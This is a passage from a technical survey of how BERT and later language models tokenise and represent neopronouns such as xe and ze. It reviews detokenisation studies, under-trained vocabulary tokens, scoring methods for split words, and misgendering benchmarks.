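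Other findings fit this account. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that the last position of a split word loses information about the individual tokens in the early layers, as if the word had replaced them. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) showed that parts of the process can be seen in a model's weights without running it on any text. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that models can put longer words together in stages. A model that receives "Layla" as L, ay and la has formed "Lay" after the first layer and the full name by the fifth.

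A model can also fail to join the pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split thousands of words that Llama2-7B normally receives whole and, near the end of the model, compared the resulting vectors with those of the intact words. The split po + or gave a vector very similar to that of "poor" (0.91, where 1 means the same direction), but err + or reached only 0.48 for "error". After advance + d, the model predicted "raft" or "iet" next, apparently because it treated the d as the start of "draft" or "diet". BERT is less prone to this mistake because ##e and a word-initial e are different tokens.

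To find which parts of the model join the pieces, the researchers copied one component's output from a successful case into a failed one. Copying the early attention output from po + or into err + or moved the final vector about halfway towards "poor". Attention thus carries a signal about the first piece. In pairs that share their first piece, such as fo + lder and fo + od, copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the feedforward output had about as large an effect as attention had in the first test. The feedforward network therefore combines the signal with the last piece, much as the detector for xe would, but it responds gradually instead of switching on at a threshold.

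Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they examined. The process takes 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text, and 1 to 5 in models that use a newer way of marking position. BERT also learns position vectors, and its base version has only 12 layers. BERT was not one of the twelve models, so this is only a reason to suspect that joining the pieces is harder for it.

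Some models can still answer questions when every word is split into pieces. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split every word in 20 sets of test questions into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model trained to follow instructions, kept 90.8% of its usual performance on average. A comparable Llama model kept 79.4%, and OLMo-2 kept 62.0%. The questions included the Winograd test, in which the model must work out who or what a pronoun refers to. Qwen's score on it fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, about chance for a choice between two candidates. On Winogrande, a similar test, Qwen scored near chance with or without splitting. Every word in the question was split, so splitting the pronoun may not have caused the fall. Models without instruction training often produced gibberish when asked to continue such texts.

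These results show that a model can handle a word that has no entry in its vocabulary. But most of them concern words that the model had seen as single tokens in training, so its layers had a well-formed representation to reproduce. BERT never receives xe as a single token. Kaplan and colleagues did test words that are always split, but a model can repeat a word correctly without being able to use it, so one that could repeat xe might still not treat it as a pronoun.

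### Why pronouns may be harder

None of these studies compares split pronouns with whole ones of the same frequency. Schick and Schütze asked about nouns and adjectives, and Garí Soler and colleagues tested nouns and verbs. Kaplan and colleagues artificially split only words of more than three letters. The argument that pronouns are harder therefore rests on reasoning rather than a direct test.

The pieces of a noun can help with its meaning. "Puppet" is a good start for "puppeteer", and even a clumsy split may leave part of the root, but nothing in x or ##e suggests a person. Nouns also tend to appear near related words, as in "washables such as trousers", from which a model can learn the topic, whereas a pronoun can appear in a sentence about anything. The model has to learn separately for each form of a pronoun where it goes in a sentence and how it refers back to someone. If it learns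 that x followed by ##e can be a subject, it still has to learn that xem is an object.

A model may still be able to learn neopronouns that are split into pieces. They follow the same grammatical rules as he and she, as *Tokenization Matters* (2023) points out, so a model already has the pattern and only has to extend it to new forms. A pronoun's position in a sentence also gives strong clues about what kind of word it is. The shared x at the start of xe, xem and xyr could help the model's layers connect them, whereas nothing in the separate vocabulary entries for he and his marks them as related.

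The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Swedish, in which the gender-neutral pronoun *hen* has been widely used for about a decade. Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, compared the vectors of *hen*, *han* (he), *hon* (she) and, as a control, *bok* (book) in a Swedish version of BERT. In the first layer, *hen* was far from *han* and *hon*, much as *bok* was. In layers 6 and 12, it was close to them. The researchers don't report whether the tokeniser splits *hen*, but the result shows that BERT's layers can move a pronoun's vector close to those of other pronouns even when it starts far away.

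Brandl and colleagues also tested *xe* in the English uncased version by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the words of a text less probable. Replacing *she* or *he* with *xe* multiplied perplexity by 2.37. Replacing either with *they* multiplied it by 1.49, although *they* is a common word with its own vocabulary entry, so splitting can't account for every difficulty with gender-neutral pronouns. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the multilingual version of BERT lost only 1.5 percentage points when *xe* replaced the original pronouns, probably because few of the answers depend on a pronoun. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks caused changes of similar size.

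Further training can also greatly change how a model represents xe, even if its vocabulary stays the same. Talat and Lauscher (2022), in *Back to the Future*, studied RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained on more text. At first, the forms of xe were at the edge of its vector space and were less similar to the word "person" than he, she and their forms were. The researchers then replaced he and she with xe throughout a collection of Wikipedia articles and trained the model further on the edited text. Afterwards, at almost every depth they examined, the forms of xe were closer to "person" than the gendered pronouns were. They describe no step that gave xe its own token, and RoBERTa almost certainly splits some of the forms, such as xyr. Closeness to one noun is a limited test of how well a model handles a pronoun, and no real collection of text uses xe for everyone. But the result shows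 that the same pieces can lead to quite different representations, depending on the sentences the model was trained on.

BERT's vocabulary has no entry for xe, so the model has no stored vector for the word and its layers must do more to build a representation from the pieces. They often do this badly for rare words, which makes Dev and colleagues' inference from a missing entry to a poor embedding a reasonable guess about xe. Confirming it would take a separate measurement of how well BERT represents xe.

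## Words that have their own entry but not the pronoun's meaning

A word can have its own entry in BERT's vocabulary and still have a poor embedding, so the converse of Dev and colleagues' inference is false. The entry gives the string one stored vector, but that vector depends on the training sentences that contain the string, and few sentences that contain xe or ze use them as pronouns.

### Xe and ze in GloVe

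GloVe, the older method with one fixed vector per word, is the clearest case. Dev and colleagues trained it on the English Wikipedia and kept every word that occurred at least five times, so both xe and ze received vectors, each 50 numbers long. GloVe counts how often two words occur near each other, which here meant within 15 words. It then adjusts the vectors until this holds as nearly as possible:

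w(i) · c(j) + b(i) + d(j) = log X(i, j)

Here X(i, j) is the number of times words i and j occur near each other. The vector of word i is w(i), while c(j) is a second vector that represents word j as a neighbour. The terms b(i) and d(j) allow for how common each word is. Words that keep similar company, such as he and him, end up with similar vectors. Dev and colleagues list the five nearest neighbours of each pronoun, sorted here into two groups:

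| Word | Forms of the same pronoun | Other neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| he | his, him, himself | man, went |
| she | her, hers, herself | woman, life |
| they | their, them | but, while, being |
| xe | none | xa, gtx, xf, tl, py |
| ze | none | ya, gan, zo, lvovic, kan |

He, she and they each have other forms of the same pronoun among their neighbours, but xe and ze have none. Dev and colleagues found that xe in Wikipedia mostly names an organisation, probably the American security company Blackwater, which called itself Xe from 2009 to 2011. The neighbours suggest that product codes also affected the embedding. "Gtx" is a line of graphics cards and "xf" is a Jaguar car, and Jaguar also makes an XE. If the software lower-cased the text, as the neighbours suggest, it treated xe, Xe and XE as one word.

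Ze is mostly a Polish word in Wikipedia. Dev and colleagues describe its neighbours as mostly Polish and mention "nie" (no), but the five neighbours in their table look more like syllables from transliterated names. That fits their finding that ze is also used as a syllable.

Dev and colleagues also measured how similar each pronoun's vector is to those of occupations such as doctor and engineer. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, *he* averages 0.51, *they* 0.40, *ze* 0.12 and *xe* −0.05. By this measure, *xe* doesn't resemble words for people the way *he* and *they* do. Rarity may explain part of the gap. The researchers suspect that the general gender dimension they tried to extract from these vectors mostly captured word frequency.

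### Other words with the same spelling

Words that share a spelling but differ in meaning are homographs, and neopronouns have many of them because they are so short. Most of these examples come from sentences that Dev and colleagues collected:

| Letters | Other uses |
|---|---|
| xe | a company; Vietnamese for "vehicle" |
| xem | Vietnamese for "watch", in a song title |
| ze | Polish for "with", in a book title |
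| zir | part of a village's name |
| ey | a Faroese vowel combination |
| em | a kind of dash |

Even when xe has its own entry, the pronoun shares that entry's vector with unrelated words spelled the same way, much as it would share the pieces x and ##e. Suppose, as in the example with x and ##e, that training settles on the average of the vectors that would suit each occurrence. Let the pronoun's ideal vector be (10, 0), the vector of he, and let the ideal vector for every other use be (0, 10). If 1 in 20 occurrences of xe is the pronoun, the vector of xe is (0.5, 9.5) and its similarity to he is 0.05. If half the occurrences are the pronoun, the vector is (5, 5) and the similarity is 0.71.

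BERT's layers, unlike GloVe, can use the surrounding words to distinguish the pronoun from the company of the same name, but only if the training text contained enough examples of each use.

German allows a comparison between a neopronoun with many homographs and one with hardly any. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tests seven language models on short German passages. Each passage introduces a person with a pronoun, sometimes continues with one to five sentences about someone else, and then leaves a gap for the first person's pronoun. The model fills the gap with er (he), sie (she) or one of two neopronouns, xier and en.

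| Pronoun | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| er | 66.5% |
| sie | 63.2% |
| xier | 66.7% |
| en | 23.5% |

The neopronouns en and xier are both rare, but the letters "en" are very common in German, where they end most infinitives and begin the prefix "ent-". Mewes and colleagues suggest that these other uses interfere with the pronoun en, while xier doesn't resemble other words. They had paired the two neopronouns with different gender-neutral noun forms, so they swapped the pairings as a check. En stayed at 23%, and xier fell only to 61%.

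Mewes and colleagues don't report how the tokenisers split either word, so their explanation is still a hypothesis. Xier's average also combines very different results from different models. The scoring may help xier as well, since it averages over tokens, and the later pieces of a split word are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. But scoring can't fully explain the result, because the models almost never chose either neopronoun when no introduction showed which pronoun the person uses. If Mewes and colleagues are right, a distinctive word split into several pieces can be easier for a model than a short one that matches a common token.

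### Singular they

"They" has an entry in BERT's vocabulary, but a large share of its occurrences in Wikipedia are plural. Dev and colleagues therefore asked whether BERT can distinguish singular "they" from plural "they".

The researchers gave BERT a sentence with its pronoun masked, together with two neighbouring sentences, and trained it to classify the missing pronoun as singular or plural. The first stage of training used sentences with *I* or *we*. In the second, they trained one classifier to distinguish singular *they* from plural *they*, and another to distinguish *he* from plural *they*. They then tested both classifiers on new passages in which the missing word was always plural *they*.

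The classifier trained with *he* recognised 83.3% of the plural passages, and the one trained with singular *they* recognised 67.7%. A third classifier, apparently trained with *she*, recognised 83.1%. Dev and colleagues conclude that BERT distinguishes plural *they* less well from singular *they* than from *he*.

Grammar could produce much of this gap. "He" takes "was" and "has", while "they" takes "were" and "have" whether it refers to one person or several. In "… was late", the verb rules out "they", so the next word is often enough for the classifier trained with "he". The verb never separates singular from plural "they", so the classifier trained with singular "they" has to infer from the passage how many people are meant, which would be harder even for a perfect model of English.

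The training examples also came from different sources. Wikipedia has few clear cases of singular they, so Dev and colleagues took them from the Non-Binary Wiki, whose texts they describe as mostly short biographies with less varied sentences than Wikipedia's. The plural examples and the sentences with he came from Wikipedia. A classifier could therefore learn to separate singular from plural they by recognising the website, but it could not use this shortcut with he. Since the test passages also came from Wikipedia, the shortcut should have raised the lower score, if it had any effect, but the shortcut makes the two scores hard to compare.

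The test also uses only plural passages, so a classifier that always answered "plural" would score 100%, and a low score may mean only that a classifier answers "singular" too readily. In an appendix, Dev and colleagues compare BERT's representations of the masked position and describe he, she and singular they as "similarly separable" from plural they, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

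Masking the pronoun also limits what the result can show about embeddings, because the classifier never receives the input embedding of *they*. The experiment tests how well BERT uses the rest of the passage, so a model with an excellent vector for *they* could still fail.

A later test, described in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024), keeps the pronouns in the text. Each passage introduced a person in one sentence ("The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full") and left a gap for the pronoun in the next. The researchers filled the gap with a form of he, she, they or xe and counted the version with the highest probability as the model's choice. BERT-large chose correctly in 78% of the passages with xe, xem or xyr, but in 60% of those with they, them or their. Choosing at random would give 25%.

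BERT-large did better with *xe*, which it probably receives in pieces, than with *they*, which has its own entries. This is weak evidence that the model understands *xe*, because it can succeed by copying the only pronoun in the passage. The scoring may also favour split words. In its basic form, it hides one token at a time, so half of *xe* stays visible while the model predicts the other half. Still, the model had the same opportunity to copy *they*, and having its own entries did not give *they* the higher score.

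### Entries with hardly any training

GloVe's vector for xe was trained on uses other than the pronoun, but some vocabulary entries have vectors with almost no training. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in the vocabulary OpenAI made for its 2019 language model GPT-2. Some models that use this vocabulary can't repeat the name.

Such entries arise because developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. A string may be frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary and nearly absent from the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to single documents. One of these documents was a list of Wordle solutions that included Swiss German words. BPE also keeps the shorter pieces it merges to build a longer token. GPT-2's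 vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" because it is part of the username "TheNitromeFan", although it rarely occurs by itself.

Land and Bartolo's method for finding these tokens starts from the stored vectors. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. If a token never occurs and each step shrinks its vector by a fraction r, then after n steps:

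length = (1 − r)ⁿ × initial length

With r at 0.00001, less than 1% of the initial length remains after 500,000 steps. An unusually short vector is therefore a sign of too little training.

This doesn't work for models that use the same vectors to receive tokens and to predict them, because every prediction also adjusts the vectors of the tokens that were wrong. Training pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused and look for others that point the same way. If v is a token's vector and u is that average, the distance is:

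distance = 1 − (v · u) / (|v| × |u|)

A distance near 0 makes a token suspect. They then give the model prompts that would normally make it repeat the token, and confirm the suspicion if the token's probability stays below 1%. To save time, they test only the most suspect 2% of the vocabulary. In OLMo v1.7, this confirmed 175 tokens, compared with 191 when they tested nearly the whole vocabulary.

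Severely under-trained tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. The same entry can be well trained in one model and useless in another. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself. In general, models with a borrowed vocabulary had more such tokens:

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
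| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | its own | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX has so few partly because its developers used the same collection of text for the vocabulary and the model.

Other researchers have found different signs of the same fault. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three detectors. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of tokens with similar vectors, GlitchProber for unusual activity inside the model, and GlitchMiner for tokens that make the model's predictions very uncertain. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), the GlitchHunter study covered seven models and 182,517 tokens.

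Developers can also prevent some of these entries. In *MUTANT* (2025), a vocabulary that used its last 10% for sequences of several words had far fewer under-trained tokens than one that kept adding ordinary pieces. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens are variable names or parts of them, and recommends limiting the influence of large code collections on the vocabulary. For existing models, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes retokenising the affected text so that the model receives other tokens in place of the bad entry, without changing the weights.

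Land and Bartolo tested only BPE models, which excludes BERT. Their second method could probably be adapted to BERT, since BERT uses the same vectors for input and prediction, and the 994 placeholders in its uncased vocabulary would supply the unused tokens. But the method detects vectors with too little training, so it would probably not flag ze, which occurs thousands of times in Wikipedia. A vector trained mainly on Polish text would look normal.

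### Xe and ze in newer vocabularies

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, reports that most encoders released in the years before 2025 reuse BERT's tokeniser. Models that reuse the uncased version therefore have an entry for ze but none for xe. ModernBERT instead has a BPE vocabulary of 50,368 entries, adapted from OLMo's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that OLMo's vocabulary is a modified version of GPT-NeoX's.

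The Pythia models also use GPT-NeoX's vocabulary. *Tokenization Matters* shows that it keeps xe, ze and ey whole but splits xem into x and em, xir into x and ir, and hir into h and ir. ModernBERT probably tokenises them the same way, unless its developers' changes affected these entries.

But "xe" may not be the entry used for the pronoun. In this kind of vocabulary, a token at the start of a word normally includes the space before it, so "xe" and " xe" are different entries. The version without a space could come from words such as "boxes" and "mixed", and would not match the pronoun in "Sam said xe was late". *Tokenization Matters* adds the version with a space as a new token, which suggests that it was missing. However, the paper's instructions list eight strings to add, and the vocabulary grew by only seven, from 50,277 to 50,284, so one of the eight may have been there already.

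Large multilingual vocabularies are more likely to have a full entry for xe. Google's Gemma has 256,000 tokens and Cohere's Command R has 255,029, more than eight times as many as BERT. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so xe (vehicle) appears as a separate word, as the pronoun does in English. A vocabulary built from plenty of Vietnamese text would very probably include xe, and perhaps xem too. Polish text could similarly add ze, which is a preposition in Polish. A developer who checked such a vocabulary would find the neopronouns, but their vectors might reflect almost entirely how the Vietnamese and Polish words are used.

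A pronoun can therefore have its own entry or be split, and in either case a model may or may not have learned it. All four combinations occur. For example, Pythia splits xe, and four of the smaller Pythia models chose the right form in less than 1% of test sentences about people who use that pronoun.

| | Pronoun use learned, at least in part | Pronoun use not learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Own entry** | he and she in BERT | xe and ze in GloVe |
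| **No entry** | xe in BERT-large, when the previous sentence has used it | xem and xir in the smaller Pythia models |

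## What BERT's score of zero on xe and ze measures

Dev and colleagues found that BERT never predicts xe or ze, even after a sentence that shows which pronoun a person uses. Their test gave BERT one masked position, which it can fill only with a single vocabulary entry. Xe has no entry in the uncased version, so its score had to be zero whatever BERT had learned. Ze has an entry in that version, so a missing entry can't explain its score of zero.

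### The two tests

For the misgendering test, Dev and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment. … was feeling sick", where the dots stand for the mask. The possessive shows which pronoun Alex uses, and BERT has to fill in the subject form. They varied the errand, the possessive and the name, using 919 names that Americans give to both boys and girls, or that have little statistical link to either, so that the name gave BERT little reason to prefer he or she.

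| Possessive shown | Correct answer | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| his | he | 86.1% | 0.670 |
| her | she | 78.5% | 0.600 |
| their | they | 52.1% | 0.391 |
| xir | xe | 0% | 0.000011 |
| zir | ze | 0% | 0.00019 |

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the correct pronoun had the highest probability.

The score for "they" may be too low. The appendix lists 20 templates (one of them twice). In seven, the word after the mask is "was", "is" or "eats", and the appendix gives no versions with "were", "are" or "eat". If BERT never chose "they" before a singular verb, its accuracy could have been at most 13 out of 20, or 65%.

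The sentences in the occupation test contain no clue about the pronoun. They have the form "… is a doctor", and Dev and colleagues averaged each pronoun's probability over 180 occupations and over two stereotyped groups.

| Pronoun | Stereotypically male occupations | Stereotypically female occupations | All 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.578 | 0.179 | 0.548 |
| she | 0.156 | 0.417 | 0.213 |
| they | 0.127 | 0.106 | 0.109 |
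| xe | 0.000021 | 0.000019 | 0.000016 |
| ze | 0.0000074 | 0.0000061 | 0.0000057 |

He and she swap places between the first two columns, while xe and ze barely change. Dev and colleagues conclude that the usual occupational stereotypes about men and women don't apply in a meaningful way to all genders. Both neopronouns received a probability below 0.000033, which is what each entry would get if BERT spread its probability evenly over the 30,522 entries of the uncased vocabulary. But few texts about a doctor use xe, so even a model that had learned the pronoun well should usually give it a low probability without a clue. The misgendering test is better evidence of a failure because it provides such a clue.

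### One mask, one entry

BERT can put "he" at a masked position because "he" is a single entry in its vocabulary. "Xe" would need two positions, one for "x" and one for "##e". The test masks only one, so BERT can produce "x was feeling sick" but not "xe was feeling sick". Even if BERT were trained on a million novels in which every character went by "xe", it would still score zero on this test with the same vocabulary.

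Whether the same applies to "ze" depends on which version of BERT Dev and colleagues used. The masked word opens its sentence, so the cased version would predict "He", which is a separate vocabulary entry from "he", and lower-case "he" would have scored very low. Since "he" scored so well, they either used the uncased version or looked up capitalised forms. If they used the uncased version, "ze" was in the vocabulary but BERT didn't predict it.

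That would be a real failure, though splitting could still have contributed to it, because BERT would have to connect the two pieces of zir with ze. The task also requires knowing which pronouns belong together. Someone who had never seen a neopronoun could not be sure from the sentence about Alex that zir goes with ze, or xir with xe. BERT has seen his and he together in a vast number of sentences, but scarce training text for ze and zir would explain the zero for ze even if the tokeniser had no effect.

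It is also unclear what the probabilities for xe refer to, because neither the paper nor its appendix explains how a word without a vocabulary entry got a probability. The probabilities for xe and ze can't both be those of the unknown token. The occupation sentences are the same for each neopronoun, so the averages would be equal, but the average for xe is nearly three times that for ze.

A common software tool could produce different figures for such words. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.pipelines.fill_mask*, in a version from 2021, accepts exactly one mask per text. If a user asks for the probability of a word that is not in the vocabulary, the program issues a warning and gives the probability of the word's first piece, which for xe would be x. Another possibility is that only xe became the unknown token, while ze kept its own entry. In both cases, the figure for xe would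 not be the probability of xe itself.

The figures from the misgendering test are consistent with this. The average for ze after zir is more than 30 times its average in the occupation sentences, as you might expect if the clue affected BERT's predictions. The average for xe after xir is slightly lower than in the occupation sentences. But the two tests use different sentences, so this is only weak evidence.

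### Scoring a word in two pieces

A fairer test uses two masks for xe, but there are several ways to combine the two positions into one score, and the choice can change whether BERT scores xe or he higher.

Take the sentences "Sam lost xyr keys. … was upset." All the numbers in this example are invented. With one mask, BERT gives he a probability of 0.10. With two masks, it gives the pieces of xe these probabilities:

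| Piece | Other piece hidden | Other piece visible |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| ##e | 0.03 | 0.60 |

Each piece is much easier to predict when the other is visible. The scores for xe then depend on what the method hides:

| Method | Score for xe | Score for he | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | impossible | 0.10 | he |
| Hide both pieces, predict each separately | 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 | 0.10 | he |
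| Predict x, then ##e with x visible | 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 | 0.10 | he |
| Hide one piece at a time | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.10 | xe |
| Left to right, averaged per token | √0.012 = 0.11 | 0.10 | xe |

The second method scores split words too low because it multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces as if they were independent, although ##e is far more likely once x is in place. The third method accounts for this by using the ordinary rule for joint probability, multiplying the probability of the first piece by the probability of the second given the first.

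Researchers use the same two approaches to get multi-token answers from BERT-type models. *X-FACTR* (2020), which tests such models on factual knowledge, describes filling all the masks at once or from left to right. The program can then mask each predicted token and predict it again with the others visible, repeating this until the answer stops changing.

The fourth method is the word-level version of pseudo-log-likelihood, a popular way to score whole sentences with BERT. A program hides each token in turn, records the logarithm of the probability BERT gives it, and adds up the results:

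PLL(sentence) = sum over all tokens of log P(token | all the other tokens)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and it avoids extremely small numbers. The method is reasonable when every word is a single token. But xe is split into x and ##e, and when the method hides one of them, the other stays visible and makes the hidden one easy to predict. In the example, this makes the score for xe 20 times higher than the left-to-right score.

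Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this happens in practice. The cased version of BERT splits "souvenir" into `so`, `##uven` and `##ir`. The word may be unexpected in a sentence, but BERT can easily guess `so` when it sees `##uven` and `##ir`. In their main collection of short sentences, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", BERT splits 19.6% of the words. The original scoring method tended to give better scores to sentences with more tokens, although longer sentences should on average be less probable. It also greatly overrated rare words.

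Their solution is to hide the current piece and all later pieces of the same word (the third method in the example). This corrected both faults and brought BERT's scores closer to those of GPT-2, which always predicts from left to right. Hiding the whole word also improved on the original method, but the scores followed word frequency less closely, which suggests that hiding the whole word penalises split words too much.

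The choice of method made less difference on a standard grammar test of 67,000 sentence pairs. BERT-large scored the correct sentence higher in 84.8% of pairs with the original method, 85.0% with the left-to-right method and 82.6% with whole words hidden. The two sentences in each pair differ very little, so most split words occur in both and their effects largely cancel out. The effect of splitting does not cancel out when he is compared with xe, because the only word that differs is whole in one sentence and split in the other.

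Even the left-to-right method fixes the number of tokens in advance, as Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge. With two masks, BERT can fill the gap with "the nurse" or "his mother" as well as xe, but one mask rules those answers out. The scores for he and xe therefore come from slightly different tasks, and the calculation doesn't account for how likely the gap is to hold one token or two.

### Choosing from a list of pronouns

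Many tests now compare a fixed list of pronouns and ignore all other words. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) uses 11 pronoun sets. Each test item states a person's pronouns and then leaves a gap, as in "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to …?" The program puts each set's object form in the gap, measures the model's prediction error on the result, and counts the form with the lowest error as the model's choice. The statement can list as many as all five forms of the set, so a model need not have learned beforehand that xyr belongs with xe. The paper tests both models that fill gaps and models that write from left to right, but not BERT.

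*Agree to Disagree?* (2025) uses a shorter list of pronouns (he, she, they and xe). It counts a model as misgendering someone if the pronoun form that makes the text most probable belongs to the wrong pronoun set. By this definition, "xem" in place of "xyr" would be a grammatical error but not misgendering.

Restricting the answers to a list of pronouns removes irrelevant competitors. In "… was feeling sick", BERT might well give "Alex" a higher probability than any pronoun, and "Alex" would fit perfectly well. The length of the list also affects what a score means, since random guessing gets 25% with four pronouns and 9% with 11. And a list can make a rare answer look more probable than it is. If BERT gave "Alex" a probability of 0.9, xe 0.0002 and he 0.0001, the test would record xe as BERT's answer.

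Limiting the comparison to a list of pronouns does not correct for differences in how many tokens they have. In the invented example, he has a left-to-right score of 0.10 and xe has 0.012. Averaging over tokens puts xe ahead, because its second piece is easy to predict and raises the average. Adding the logarithms without averaging tends to favour words with fewer tokens, since each extra piece can only lower the total. The effect may also differ between forms of the same pronoun. Himself is one token in uncased BERT, while xemself takes several, so a test of reflexives could favour or penalise the neopronoun more than a test of subject forms does.

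### BERT's results with a fairer score

BERT-large scored 78% on xe and 60% on they in a test by Gautam and colleagues. They avoided single-mask prediction so that models would receive xe as usual, often as two tokens, rather than as the unknown token. Instead, they compared the pseudo-log-likelihoods of complete texts, one text for each pronoun.

Their result is a long way from zero, but the method of scoring isn't the only difference between the tests:

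| | 2021 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Clue | xir | xe, xem or xyr |
| Correct answer | xe | the same form as the clue |
| Where the answer comes from | one masked position | a list of four pronouns |
| Random guessing | not stated | 25% |
| Result for xe | 0% | 78% (BERT-large) |

BERT can copy the clue in the 2024 test but not in the 2021 test, because the 2021 text doesn't contain the correct form. Rescoring the 2021 sentences from left to right, first with xir as the clue and then with xe itself, would show how much of the gap comes from the single mask and how much from the harder task.

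The 78% may be inflated, because Gautam and colleagues cite the correction for split words but do not say whether they applied it. Another of their results suggests that inflation is not the main explanation. When they scored the sentences without any introduction, so that no pronoun was correct, all the models chose he most often, followed by she, with they and xe behind. If the scoring method strongly favoured split words, BERT would have chosen xe frequently there too. The method may still give xe a smaller advantage, since the encoders' choices were more evenly spread than those of other models.

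In these short texts the first pronoun is always the correct answer, so BERT can succeed by copying it without linking it to the right person. To make the task harder, Gautam and colleagues added sentences about someone else, such as "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." A single added sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average across all the models. Two people who tried a sample of the tasks got 99.8% right.

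Encoders were least accurate with one added sentence and partly recovered with more. With two or more, BERT-large's most common error was to predict the pronoun it would have predicted without an introduction. In those cases, it would often use he for someone who goes by xe. MosaicBERT, a version trained on much more text, was more reliable, with 95% accuracy without added sentences and 87% with five. Those figures are averages over all four pronouns, so they don't show its accuracy on xe.

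### Producing and understanding a pronoun

Both tests measure whether BERT can produce a pronoun. But developers mostly use BERT to search and sort existing texts, so it matters more whether BERT interprets xe correctly in those texts.

A model can interpret a neopronoun correctly and fail to produce it, or the reverse. BERT might link "xir" to Alex in "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment" and still put "he" in the next sentence. It might also repeat "xe" correctly without having linked it to anyone.

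A test of understanding should leave xe in the text and ask BERT to predict a different word, as Schick and Schütze did with rare words. For example, the text could be "Sam phoned the twins because xe was lonely. The lonely person was …", with "Sam" as the correct answer. BERT might choose Sam only because a single name fits the second sentence, so the test would also need versions with he and with a meaningless word in place of xe. If BERT did no better with xe than with the meaningless word, it would not be using xe as a pronoun.

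The closest existing tests are of coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person or thing. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) tested several systems on 95 documents chosen because they contain more varied language about gender than newspapers do. The systems found at least 95% of uses of he and she and about 90% of uses of they, but only about 13% of neopronouns. Two of the systems, both from Stanford, found no neopronouns.

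Brandl and colleagues ran another system, NeuralCoref, on 720 English sentences that each mention two people and a pronoun. They counted how often the system linked the pronoun to the right person:

| Pronoun | Correct links |
|---|---|
| he | 43.8% |
| she | 42.9% |
| they | 27.9% |
| xe | 0% |

In most cases NeuralCoref did not link xe to anything. This score of zero differs from the one in the 2021 test because NeuralCoref never had to produce xe. But NeuralCoref is a different system from BERT, and a coreference system can fail for reasons unrelated to its word vectors. For example, if its programmers gave it a list of pronouns that left out xe, the quality of xe's vector would make no difference.

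For BERT itself, the evidence is less direct. Brandl and colleagues found that xe multiplies the perplexity of English sentences by 2.37, but perplexity combines producing with understanding. It includes the probability of xe and also the probabilities of the other words when xe is visible. A rough calculation can separate the two. If only the pronoun's probability changed, then in a passage of N tokens:

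perplexity ratio = (probability of he / probability of xe)^(1/N)

The example passage has about 20 tokens. For xe alone to raise its perplexity by a factor of 2.37, xe would have to be about 30 million times less probable than he. In the occupation test the ratio was about 34,000, which would raise perplexity by a factor of only 1.7. The rest of the increase would have to come from BERT predicting the surrounding words less well when it reads xe. However, this calculation combines figures from two different sets of sentences, and the occupation figure for xe may not describe xe at all.

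Their test of whether one sentence follows from another measures understanding more cleanly, because the model only has to choose a label. They tested XLM-R, a larger multilingual encoder, as well as multilingual BERT. On 924 English examples containing pronouns, XLM-R's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.1% when xe replaced he and she. The one-point drop understates how many answers changed, because some went from wrong to right and offset others that went from right to wrong.

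## How later language models handle neopronouns

By mid-2025, the best language models almost always filled a blank with the right neopronoun when the preceding sentence listed all its forms. They were less reliable when they continued a text freely, and often switched to another pronoun or avoided pronouns altogether. The newest model with full results in these tests is Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, so later models may do better.

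Most of these models write text from left to right, one token at a time. They can produce xe as two tokens, which BERT could not do in the single-mask test. A low score is therefore better evidence of what they have learned than it was for BERT.

### The first tests, in 2023

MISGENDERED, described earlier, tests whether a model can fill a blank with the right form of a person's stated pronouns. Hossain and colleagues wrote ten texts for each of the five pronoun forms and combined them with 500 American first names, which gave 3.8 million items. They tested 19 models with up to about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

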